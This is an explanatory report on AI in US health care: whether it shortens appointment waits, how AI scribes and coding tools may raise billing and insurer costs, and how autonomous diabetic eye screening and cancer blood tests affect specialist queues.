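Clinics also reserve appointments for particular doctors, visit types and follow-ups, so an opening in one category may not help a new patient waiting for another. Medicare's fees give practices a reason to offer the slot to an existing patient. A canceled appointment may go unused unless the clinic can quickly reach someone who wants it. Some health systems use automated waitlists to offer patients earlier openings, but *Automated Waitlists for Ambulatory Appointment Scheduling* (Woodcock, Profeta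 and Siegel, 2026) reports limited evidence that they improve access.

Shorter waits may also increase demand, as people who had given up or gone to an emergency room start booking appointments again. The wait then returns to its old length, but more people get care, so a study that measured only waiting times would miss the improvement.

### Have waits fallen?

No published study appears to have measured whether patients wait less for an appointment after a practice adopts AI to save its clinicians time. The closest claims come from companies such as Abridge, which advertises a 43% increase in clinicians' ability to fit in at least one more urgent patient per session at WVU Medicine in West Virginia. That figure is more directly related to access than a revenue figure is, but it doesn't measure how many patients were seen or how many days they waited.

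National figures show no clear improvement in waits for new patients. In a July 2026 poll of medical groups by the Medical Group Management Association, 46% said new patients waited about as long as a year earlier, 28% said waits were longer and 22% said they were shorter. *New patient wait times largely hold flat in 2026* (Harrop, 2026) reports nearly the same pattern in 2025. By then AI scribes had spread widely, and experts cited by KFF Health News estimate that a third of providers have access to one. The poll didn't compare practices with and without scribes, so waits might have been longer without them.

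In their comments, some practices that had hired more clinicians reported longer waits, others shorter waits, and others no change. Some waits grew because a nearby specialist retired or the local population increased. At one practice, established patients came back more often and missed fewer appointments, which left fewer openings for new patients. If hiring a clinician doesn't reliably shorten waits, the effect of an extra half visit a week from each clinician would be very hard to detect in a national poll.

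A shorter wait may also mean that patients have lost their insurance or gone elsewhere, so Harrop recommends tracking waits together with the number of new patients and the share of appointments filled. Researchers could start with the data the JAMA and UCSF teams already have on whether visits were with new or established patients, since neither article reports which group got the extra appointments.

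## Whether AI raises the price of the same care

An AI scribe that adds only half a visit a week can still change what every visit costs, because the visit note is used to justify the bill. At UCSF, physicians who used scribes billed slightly more relative value units (RVUs) per visit than those who didn't. Insurers say AI has added hundreds of millions of dollars to their costs without a matching change in care. Hospitals answer that their patients are sicker and that AI helps record their illnesses accurately. Even if a bill is more accurate, the insurer can pay more for the same treatment.

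### How a fuller note raises the bill

When a doctor bills an office visit by complexity, the billing level depends partly on how many conditions the doctor addresses. Suppose a doctor reviews a patient's high blood pressure and diabetes, both stable, and renews a drug for each. A doctor in a hurry might write only about the blood pressure, while an AI scribe would record both conditions.

| | Short note | Fuller note |
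|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the note | High blood pressure | High blood pressure and diabetes |
| Visit level | 3 | 4 |
| Medicare rate, 2026 | $95.19 | $135.61 |
| Patient's 20% share, after the deductible | $19.04 | $27.12 |

The doctor treated both conditions, so level 4 is correct and the short note would have cost the practice $40.42. If the patient had only mentioned the diabetes, which another clinic manages, and the doctor had done nothing about it, level 4 would be upcoding, though the scribe's note might look much the same.

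Insurers pay for most hospital admissions by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of similar stays with a set price. Many types of stay have higher-paying groups for patients with complications or other illnesses. Human coders used to search the charts for these secondary diagnoses (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, 2026). AI can now scan notes and laboratory results and propose these diagnoses.

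For example, suppose a woman loses blood while giving birth, and a routine test shows that her hemoglobin has dropped. A busy coder might overlook the result, but software flags it as anemia from blood loss. The hospital adds the diagnosis to the claim, and the stay moves into a higher-paying group, even if her treatment is the same. According to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), the national federation of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, says AI can easily detect such diagnoses because they can come from a single laboratory value.

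### Higher visit levels at clinics with scribes

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* uses claims from 2018 to 2024 to study six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. It comes from Trilliant Health, a research company that advises providers, insurers and drugmakers. The share of visits coded as high intensity (level 4 or 5) rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. At one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5% to 80%.

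The study has no comparison group of health systems without scribes, and scribes spread quickly only toward the end of the period. In 2021, new billing rules also made a visit's billing level depend on medical decision-making or total time, with less weight on the patient's history and physical exam.

An earlier Trilliant analysis found that in physician offices generally, the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023, or 1.3 points a year. At the six systems, the share billed at levels 4 and 5 together rose by 1.2 to 2.0 points a year. The two measures aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that much of the increase at the six systems would have happened without scribes.

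Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024, which leaves out the immediate effect of the new rules. The high-intensity share for established patients rose in every group of diagnoses. It rose from 63.1% to 72.6% for mental disorders but only from 39.7% to 41.8% for skin diseases. Practices may still have been learning the new rules during those years.

Trilliant thinks fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy involving software companies or doctors at unrelated health systems. But bills could rise without a conspiracy if many health systems bought software that suggested the highest code a note could support.

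*Administrative AI* (2026), an April report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) on a closed workshop, describes a health system where level 4 visits by established patients rose 7% and level 5 visits rose 5% after it adopted a scribe. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF estimate. At Medicare rates, a provider would have to bill about 25 visits a month at level 4 instead of level 3 to bring in that much more.

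The figures come from an evaluation of the financial return on a scribe made by Suki, which would benefit from a high number. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that PHTI repeated the $1,004 figure in October, so the two reports that include it count as one finding.

Insurers at the workshop said coding intensity rose as soon as providers turned the tools on. Caroline Pearson, PHTI's director, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all acknowledged the effect in private. But in April she told Axios that there wasn't good data for 2025 to back up such claims.

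The October report *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare* is mainly about incentives (Pennic, 2026, *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*). Fee-for-service favors billing and other administrative tools, and Pearson adds that these tools are unregulated and can make money for the organizations that buy them (Owens, 2026, *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*). PHTI expects AI to make care more expensive unless government and industry intervene. This forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how much prices have already risen.

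### What Blue Cross insurers found in hospital bills

Insurers have an interest in this dispute because they pay the bills. Gale (2025), in *Payers Blame Aggressive Coding as the AI War Escalates*, reports that Elevance Health and Centene have also blamed aggressive coding when explaining disappointing results to investors. But insurers hold the claims data, and their analysts have produced the most detailed evidence on hospital stays.

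Wennberg and colleagues work for Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that serves Blue Cross insurers. They analyzed privately insured hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025. To estimate how much coding changes added to spending, they compared actual spending in the later part of the period with what spending would have been if the share of stays coded as complex had not changed. Among about 62 million members, hospital spending per person rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024. The researchers attributed a fifth of that increase, about 1.8 percentage points, to the coding changes.

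The researchers then compared the 10% of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest with the rest. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the fastest-growing group and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. The first group was bound to show a larger increase because hospitals were sorted by growth. They weren't sorted by AI use, so the link to AI depends mostly on timing.

For childbirth, Wennberg and colleagues compared two groups of hospitals. The share of maternity stays coded with anemia from blood loss grew by more than 30% in one group, and grew less or fell in the other.

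| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: blood transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: blood transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started with about half as many anemia codes as the others, so they may have been missing real cases. If the other hospitals coded correctly and had similar patients, catching up with them would explain about half the increase. It wouldn't explain why the fast-growing hospitals ended up with 50% more codes than the others but almost the same transfusion rate.

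One Blue Cross insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays coded for anemia had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. This is the best evidence of upcoding so far, since the auditors checked the diagnosis itself. But the insurer ran the audit, picked one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, and didn't report how many charts it reviewed. Wennberg and colleagues don't say whether that system used AI.

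The widely reported figure of $2.3 billion is much less certain. According to BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, AI coding tools may account for about $663 million of what insurers spent on hospital stays, and more aggressive coding may explain $1.67 billion or more of their outpatient costs. BCBSA doesn't show how it calculated either amount, and Wennberg and colleagues analyzed only inpatient claims. BCBSA gives one comparison based on known AI use, but it covers a single hospital and can't support a national estimate. At that hospital, which had announced a switch to AI, a measure of patients' complexity rose 6.7%, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the state.

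In September 2026, BCBSA published a new estimate that more intense coding of inpatient care added $942 million to its insurers' costs in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million, or about 70%. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55% in just under three years and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33%. More patients were also diagnosed with anemia, but transfusions didn't increase.

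BCBSA doesn't attribute the whole $942 million to AI. Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, told CNBC that multiple factors contribute and that the findings suggest AI is "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny. Blue Cross companies cover more than 100 million people, so the amount averages less than $5 per member per year. This estimate overlaps with the earlier one in time and subject, so adding the two would count some spending twice.

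### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association rejects the insurers' explanation. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) argues that hospital patients really are sicker because the population is aging, chronic disease is more common, and simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics, leaving hospitals with the harder cases. The association also says that changes in billing rules have led doctors to report more specific and more serious diagnoses, and that AI makes coding more accurate while people still check the results.

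The AHA attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker patients. It also cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average payment weight of a hospital's diagnosis-related groups (DRGs). Adding diagnosis codes raises it even if the patients haven't changed, so it can't be used to determine whether the codes are accurate.

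Sicker patients are a poor explanation for an eightfold rise in one diagnosis among new mothers at a single hospital system, though they could explain a gradual national increase. Births also haven't moved to outpatient clinics on any large scale. The AHA's point about billing rules is stronger for office visits, where the rules changed in 2021, in the middle of Trilliant's study.

Others on the hospitals' side argue that doctors used to record too little. Shawn Stack, a policy analyst at HFMA, the finance managers' association, says in its *Payer study* (2026) that AI tools often find conditions that were already in the record but not consistently coded. Trilliant suggests that some doctors coded low because they feared prosecution for false claims. Companies that sell the tools also say they correct years of missing documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health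 costs. Billing companies disagree*).

Stack also disputes the use of transfusions as a test, since doctors treat many cases of anemia after childbirth with iron or just monitor the patient. The insurers' own data support this, with only about one transfusion for every seven anemia codes at hospitals where coding barely changed. But at hospitals where coding grew quickly, the ratio fell from one in five to one in ten, so many of the added diagnoses were probably milder cases or mistakes.

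The AHA accuses insurers of upcoding too. It cites a 2025 finding by Congress's Medicare advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare Advantage plans. One insurer settled a federal lawsuit over upcoding in March 2026, and Massachusetts sued another in May. These cases are a good reason to doubt that insurers judge coding neutrally, but they don't show that hospitals' codes are right.

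### How to tell accurate coding from upcoding

Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, a physician and vice president at BCBSA, concedes "an element of correct coding" but thinks upcoding is more likely. Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, told a conference in March that the truth is "probably somewhere in between", according to HFMA.

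Claims alone can't show how much of the increase is accurate. An independent audit could, if reviewers randomly sampled charts from before and after a hospital adopted AI and checked each added diagnosis against clinical criteria. For anemia, they could look at hemoglobin results and any treatment or follow-up, such as iron or extra blood tests. They would also need to look for diagnoses the hospital had missed, because auditing only billed codes would not find undercoding. The reviewers shouldn't know which charts came from AI.

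Office visits are harder to audit because the dispute is often about what the doctor considered, and a note can make a passing remark look like a decision. Trilliant points out that AI scribes create a digital record of each visit, including its length, which auditors could compare with the bill. This would work only if health systems kept enough of the original record, because comparing the bill with the AI's finished note would miss anything the AI had added or exaggerated.

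A correct diagnosis may have no effect on care. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that some "clinically just don't really matter", according to Bot Mutiny. A hospital that adds a correct but unimportant diagnosis hasn't broken the rules, yet the insurer pays more for the same care. Complex stays are priced higher because complex patients are expected to need more work. If AI adds many milder cases to the complex group, those prices become too high on average, even if every code is accurate.

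Measuring AI's own contribution requires comparing providers that adopt it with similar ones that don't. Neprash's team has begun a nationwide study of AI scribes, funded by the National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health says the concern behind the study is that fuller notes could lead to more diagnoses per visit, more procedures and higher billing levels. A study on that scale could show whether the small increase in RVUs per visit at UCSF is typical, but it would need chart reviews to show whether the added codes were accurate.

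### When insurers automatically pay less

Insurers can respond to higher codes by paying the extra cost, cutting their rates for everyone, or downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower level than the provider billed. PHTI reports that some insurers use algorithms to find and lower visit levels that look too high, for example by comparing a doctor with others who treat similar patients. The AHA complains that insurers often do this without reading the medical record, and that hospitals must then appeal to get the full payment. Chalker says a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial at Blue Cross companies, but it's unclear whether that includes visits the insurer accepts but pays at a lower level.

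Downcoding can hurt practices that never used AI. Suppose two practices each have 1,000 visits a year, of which 400 qualify for level 4 and the rest for level 3. One adopts AI and bills 500 at level 4. The insurer pays Medicare rates and lowers every tenth level 4 claim to level 3. The practice with AI gains $4,042 from its extra level 4 claims and loses $2,021 to downcoding, for a net gain of $2,021. The practice without AI bills correctly and loses $1,617.

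Either practice could appeal, but each appeal would recover only $40.42, which may not cover the staff time. A large health system can spread the cost of a billing department over thousands of claims, while a small office may accept the loss. Insurers could reduce this problem by targeting only practices whose levels rise suddenly. Comparing practices with one another instead is riskier for a small office that treats sicker patients.

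PHTI warns that downcoding may harm small, rural and independent providers most, because they are less likely to have AI. The warning relies on federal data about hospitals that use predictive AI, so the effect on small doctors' offices is an inference. Nobody knows yet how much downcoding has saved insurers or cost practices. If the losses are large, some practices might stop accepting an insurer's patients, which would reduce those patients' access to care.

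Doctors' opposition and pressure from state regulators have led several insurers to pause, delay or withdraw downcoding policies. Lawmakers in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. These limits would protect practices that bill correctly, but insurers would bear more of the cost of inflated codes and could pass it on in premiums.

### From higher bills to skipped care

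Researchers have measured parts of the path from AI to higher bills. The later steps, which matter most for access, are mostly inferences.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Providers with AI bill at higher levels | Measured against a comparison group at UCSF; inferred from timing in the Blue Cross studies |
| Insurers pay more for similar care | Estimated from claims, with few measures of treatment |
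| Premiums rise | Inferred from insurers' forecasts |
| Patients pay more for a visit | Follows from the terms of many insurance plans; nobody has measured the total |
| Patients skip care because of AI-related costs | Inferred |

The consulting firm PwC expects the cost of treating the same patient to rise 9% in 2027 for employer plans and 8.5% for individual coverage, according to DHInsights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026). The employer-plan increase would be the highest in 17 years. Nearly 70% of the insurers PwC surveyed ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes, according to Olsen's *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (2026).

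That survey measures what insurers believe, and they have reason to blame providers. Only about 20% named AI as the largest cause, according to Becker's *UnitedHealthcare CEO*. Labor and supplies still account for more of the increase, according to a PwC report author cited in Fortune (2026). A rough calculation also suggests that inpatient coding plays a limited role. If covering one person costs an illustrative $9,000 a year, a 9% increase adds $810. BCBSA's inpatient estimate, at less than $5 per member per year, is under 1% of that increase. Outpatient coding could add much more, but nobody has published a reliable estimate.

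The increase may also slow. UnitedHealthcare's chief executive expects AI's effect on costs to reach "saturation", Becker's reports. Once nearly every provider uses the tools and has coded what they can find, spending would stop rising for that reason, but it wouldn't return to its old level unless insurers cut their prices. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, predicts that AI will "turbocharge" billing in the short term and save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Savings that arrive years later would do little for patients who can't afford care now.

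Higher billing codes affect patients soonest through their share of the bill. Someone who hasn't met their deductible would pay the entire extra $40.42 for a level 4 visit at Medicare rates. With 20% coinsurance, they would pay $8.08 more, and with a flat copayment they would pay nothing extra. After a hospital stay, many patients have reached their plan's yearly out-of-pocket limit, so the insurer pays the added cost and eventually passes it on through premiums.

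More than a quarter of adults delay or skip care because of cost, so even small increases could matter to people with high deductibles. But no published study appears to have followed patients after AI raised their bills to see whether they put off the next visit. Researchers could test this by comparing patients with and without deductibles at clinics that adopt AI scribes. If higher bills keep people away, return visits should drop more among patients who pay the difference themselves.

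## Whether earlier detection leads to treatment or to longer queues

Patients miss care because of the cost and because they need another appointment in another building. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina for years before a person's sight changes noticeably. Guidelines therefore recommend a yearly eye exam for most adults with diabetes, but many never make the separate trip to an eye clinic. In 2018, the FDA authorized software that does this exam in a primary care office. US clinics have used it longer than any other autonomous diagnostic software, so it offers the best evidence on what happens after AI finds a disease.

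Some patients the software flags will get treatment that saves their sight, while others may join a specialist's queue that was already too long.

### From the camera to the referral

A staff member with about four hours of training takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks the focus, exposure and framing, and prompts the operator to retake a poor picture. Other algorithms detect signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and the software combines their findings into one result. The exam takes five to ten minutes, and the result usually follows within a minute.

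The software recommends referral to a specialist when it detects more than mild retinopathy or macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina. Otherwise, it recommends repeating the exam in 12 months. If it reports that the images are unreadable, the operator can try again with drops that widen the pupils. If that fails too, the patient needs an ordinary eye exam.

Digital Diagnostics makes the system, which it first sold as IDx-DR and now calls LumineticsCore. Two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, also have FDA clearance, according to the trade journal Retinal Physician.

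The FDA based its decision partly on a trial at ten primary care sites. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared the software with expert graders who had wider photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. The software caught 173 of the 198 people with disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with disease that it flags) was 87.2%. Its specificity (the share of people without disease that it clears) was 90.7%.

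The software missed one case in eight, but eye doctors miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye through a lens found between 33% and 73% of cases, judged by the same standard. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, but the trial used an independent reading center.

### How many more patients get the exam

The ACCESS eye trial, which has no connection to Medicare's ACCESS model, enrolled 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, at two Johns Hopkins diabetes clinics in Baltimore. None had had an eye exam in the previous six months. Researchers randomly assigned 81 to an AI exam on the spot. The other 83 got a referral to an eye care provider, a scripted talk about why the exam matters and a handout on how to get one.

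Everyone in the AI group completed the eye exam, compared with 18 people (22%) in the referral group within six months. Full completion in the AI group was almost guaranteed because these patients were already on site and had agreed to take part. The referral group's result is more informative. Nearly four in five of these young people had no recorded eye visit, even though they received more coaching than most clinics offer.

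Adults in ordinary primary care gained less. Johns Hopkins Medicine began installing the system in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. From 2019 to 2021, the share of patients with diabetes who had a yearly eye exam, by AI or by an ophthalmologist, rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at clinics that got the system and stayed at about 40% at the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the AI clinics gained 7.6 percentage points relative to the others (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1).

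Among Black patients, the share who had an exam rose by 12.2 points at the AI clinics and fell by 0.6 points elsewhere. At the AI clinics, the share rose by 13.7 points among Medicaid patients but by only 2.8 points among patients who didn't speak English. The clinics weren't chosen at random, and the pandemic was disrupting routine care, so AI may not explain the whole difference. Nearly half the patients at the AI clinics still had no exam in 2021. A camera in the clinic saves patients a trip, but someone still has to offer the exam and find ten minutes to do it.

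Safety-net clinics could gain more, because fewer than a third of federally qualified health centers offer eye care on site. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at two such clinics in San Diego County. Adults who haven't had an eye exam in the past 11 months get either an immediate exam with EyeArt or the usual referral, and both groups get help booking appointments. The clinic processes referrals to a retina specialist within 24 hours of a positive result and referrals to an ophthalmologist within 72 hours of an unreadable result.

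About 59% of patients at these clinics had been screened in the previous year, and Diaz and colleagues planned to analyze 722 people to detect a rise to 69%. The trial was due to finish in April 2026 with 548 participants, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence*, Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry. Its results don't appear to have been published. The smaller sample matters little for exam completion, since patients in the AI group have their exam on the day they enroll, but it could be too small to detect a modest difference in how many people receive a diagnosis.

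Digital Diagnostics' *Autonomous AI at Point-of-Care Improves Eye Exam Rates for Patients with Diabetes* describes another federally qualified health center, where exam completion rose from 16% to 35% between April 2021 and June 2023. That is a large gain from a very low starting rate, but the figures come from the manufacturer and there was no comparison group.

### Whether flagged patients reach a specialist

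In the ACCESS eye trial, the software flagged 25 of the 81 young people, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. The trial compared this rate with 22% in the referral group. But the flagged patients had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the referral group had only heard that they should get checked. The comparison therefore reflects how much a positive result motivates people, as well as how easy it was to get an exam.

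The AI group made 16 visits to eye care providers and the referral group made 18. None of the 18 patients in the referral group had diabetic eye disease. A retina specialist who checked the AI group's photographs found a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had disease and 15 were false alarms. The software isn't authorized for people under 22, and when few people in a group have the disease, a high proportion of positive results will be false alarms. Even so, the patients who made visits in the AI group were more likely to need them.

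*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies, three of them from the United States. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a specialist appointment after AI screening as under the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The results varied widely, and some programs also sent text reminders or phoned patients to book the visit. In one US program that made such calls, 55% of referred patients had seen a specialist after a year, three times the earlier rate.

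A randomized trial in Rwanda, which Leigh and colleagues include, comes closest to isolating one way AI might help, by giving patients their results during the visit. The software read every patient's photographs. Half the patients it flagged got their results immediately, and the rest got them three to five days later, after a person had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second. Immediate results seem to account for a gain of about 12 percentage points, much less than the 42 in the ACCESS eye trial.

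*Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) reports that 69.2% of the 279 patients flagged by AI in a San Francisco Bay Area program saw an ophthalmologist within 90 days. The comparison with human readers covers only visits to the university's own eye institute, where 35.5% of patients flagged by AI and 12.0% of those flagged by people followed up. The AI results arrived within 48 hours, while results from human readers took up to a week.

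This comparison probably makes AI look better than it is. According to Leigh and colleagues, the program began in September 2019 and relied on human readers for its first 18 months. That period included the first year of the pandemic, when many people avoided clinics. Leigh and colleagues rate the study as having a serious risk of bias.

*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,745 adults referred to the Johns Hopkins eye institute, some through an ordinary primary care referral and others after a positive or unreadable AI exam. After adjustment, the AI program was associated with more Black patients reaching an eye specialist (p = 0.02). Leong and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it is limited to one health system.

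Patients referred by AI and those referred in the ordinary way both arrived with good sight, typically 20/25 in the weaker eye, according to a preprint of the study, *Autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease at primary care improves ophthalmic access*. The researchers interpret this as a sign that AI reached high-risk patients before they lost vision. But because sight on arrival didn't differ between the two groups, the study can't show that AI preserved anyone's vision. The researchers also warn that even perfect screening won't improve outcomes unless patients can get further evaluation and treatment, according to The Ophthalmologist.

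### What 1,000 AI exams mean for the specialist

Suppose a clinic uses the software to examine 1,000 patients with diabetes, 200 of whom have more than mild eye disease. That share is realistic. The pivotal trial deliberately recruited some people at higher risk, but 97 of the 500 other participants analyzed had disease.

With a sensitivity of 87.2%, the software finds about 174 of the 200 patients with disease and misses 26. With a specificity of 90.7%, it wrongly refers about 74 of the 800 patients without disease. In all, 248 people go to a specialist, and 70% of them have the disease.

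Without AI, the clinic would tell all 1,000 patients to see an eye specialist. If 400 used to go, the software cuts first appointments to 248. If only 150 used to go, it raises them to 248. The specialist's load therefore falls if more than about a quarter of patients used to attend routine exams, and rises if fewer did.

Unreadable images move that dividing line, because those patients need a specialist whether or not they have disease. In the pivotal trial, the software couldn't read the images of 4% of patients, but almost a quarter of patients needed drops to get a result. Two US programs that didn't use drops had far more unreadable images (29.4% and 35%), according to Leigh and colleagues. The table assumes the same share of patients would need a referral.

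| Unreadable exams | Referrals per 1,000 patients | Load falls if past attendance was above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 25% |
| 4% (pivotal trial) | 278 | 28% |
| 29.4% (US program without drops) | 469 | 47% |
| 35% (Bay Area program without drops) | 511 | 51% |

At a clinic where 40% of patients saw an eye doctor before the software was introduced, the software would reduce the specialist's workload if 4% of exams were unreadable but increase it if 35% were. Taking a few minutes to give patients eye drops could matter more than a small improvement in the algorithm.

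Newer cameras may solve much of this problem. Eyewire's *AEYE Health partners with Topcon Healthcare announce results of autonomous DR screening* reports that AEYE-DS gave every patient a result with a newer camera. More than 99% of patients got one on the first attempt without eye drops. The figures come from the companies, which were still seeking clearance to use AEYE-DS with that camera.

Results at a clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario, were close to those in the second row of the table. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that the clinic used EyeArt to examine 202 patients and referred 55 of them (27.2%). The software couldn't complete the exams of 13 of those 55 patients.

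The number of referrals also depends heavily on the software. In an English evaluation of eight systems on the same set of screening visits, the share flagged ranged from 23% to 74%, according to Retinal Physician. In England, a human grader checks flagged images before anyone sees a specialist. A US clinic that autonomously used the system with the highest rate would refer nearly three-quarters of its patients and save the specialist very little work.

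The table assumes that every patient has the AI exam and that everyone referred goes to the appointment, but attendance is lower in practice. If 22% of the 1,000 patients go for routine exams, as in the ACCESS eye trial, the specialist has 220 first appointments, and about 44 of those patients have disease. If all 1,000 have a readable AI exam and 64% of those referred follow through, the specialist has 159 first appointments, but 111 of those patients have disease. These rates come from young people in a trial, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what would happen among adults.

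People with disease have to come back after the first appointment for monitoring or treatment. If each needs two more visits that year, the total is 308 visits with routine referral and 381 with AI, almost a quarter more, even though AI leads to fewer first appointments. Screening is meant to bring these people into care, but other patients will wait longer if the specialist has no room for the extra visits.

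### A busier eye clinic in Bangladesh

A randomized trial tested whether the same software lets specialists get through more patients. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 105 clinic days in Bangladesh to one of two groups, in which the AI result was either used or ignored. On days when it was used, eligible patients whom the software cleared could leave without seeing one of the three specialists, and others in the walk-in queue took their places.

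The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on AI days and 1.14 on other days, a gain of 40%. Among all patients, the gain was 21%. The gain came from the 331 patients whose visit ended with the AI exam, not from specialists working faster. Counting only visits that involved a specialist, the rate was about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour on both AI days and other days.

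More people got a result on AI days, and the specialists saw more complex patients on average, so they spent their time on people more likely to need it. But the clinic didn't schedule more eye treatments. It scheduled 0.61 a day with AI and 0.70 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

Software should also be able to take healthy patients out of a specialist's queue in the United States, but the 40% gain probably won't carry over. The Bangladeshi clinic had no appointment slots and far more patients than it could see, so another patient was always ready to be seen. Abramoff and colleagues point out that in a clinic with appointments, the result would depend on how many extra slots the schedulers opened. A US eye practice would also have to be willing to give up the fees from easy routine exams.

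### More detection with the same scanners

Eye screening can relieve specialists because it replaces some of their routine exams. Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs the CODEX program at UCSF, argues in the short essay *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis* that many other uses of AI would only add patients. He reasons that a patient whom AI flags for possible lung cancer still needs a CT scan, a specialist and perhaps a biopsy. If the number of scanners and specialists stays the same, he writes, these patients and everyone else are "just queuing for longer".

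At a clinic that is nearly full, even a few extra patients can make waits much longer. In a simple queue model, the average wait doubles when demand rises from 98 to 99 patients for every 100 appointments.

Ranji's evidence comes from England, where the National Health Service (NHS) tested Galleri, a blood test that looks for signs of many cancers at once. The trial enrolled more than 140,000 adults in 8 of the country's 21 cancer regions and gave half of them the test each year. In *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (2026), Sean Mann and colleagues at the research organization RAND looked at what happened to everyone else, counting how many patients referred for suspected head and neck, lung, or upper digestive cancers waited more than 28 days for an answer.

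In the six months after the trial began, the share with a delay rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the participating regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% in the other regions. After adjustment, the difference was 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). It was 4.8 points in the next six months and no longer statistically significant after that. At first, referrals for these cancers also rose more in the participating regions, which fits Ranji's explanation.

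Most of the early gap arose because waits fell elsewhere, while those in the participating regions grew by only one point. The trial may have kept those regions from sharing in a national improvement. But its organizers chose the regions deliberately, and the regions may have recovered from the pandemic at different speeds. Delays also didn't rise significantly for breast, skin and lower digestive cancers, which account for more than half of cancer referrals in England.

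The study is only indirectly relevant to AI. The blood test uses AI to interpret DNA, but the crowding would be the same if a chemist read the results. A diagnostic chatbot might lead to more scans, or to fewer if it rules out unlikely diseases. Ranji finds it plausible that AI-assisted diagnosis leads to more testing, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether it does. The United States also differs from England because a hospital that is paid for each scan has a reason to buy another scanner, though it can't add specialists as quickly.

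The effect faded after a year, which suggests that the regions may have added capacity or found ways to handle the extra patients. A temporary delay could be worth accepting if a test saves enough lives, but the benefit here is uncertain. The NHS-Galleri trial found fewer of the most advanced cancers among people who had the test, but no reduction in late-stage cancers overall.

### Findings that nobody was looking for

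An incidental finding is something a test reveals that it wasn't ordered to look for, such as a spot on the lung in a scan taken after a car crash. AI that reads every scan could flag more of these spots, including some early cancers that a hurried radiologist would have missed or left out of the report. The patient benefits only if someone arranges the next step and the finding turns out to need treatment. Many of these spots are harmless, and each follow-up scan takes up scanner time that other patients are waiting for.

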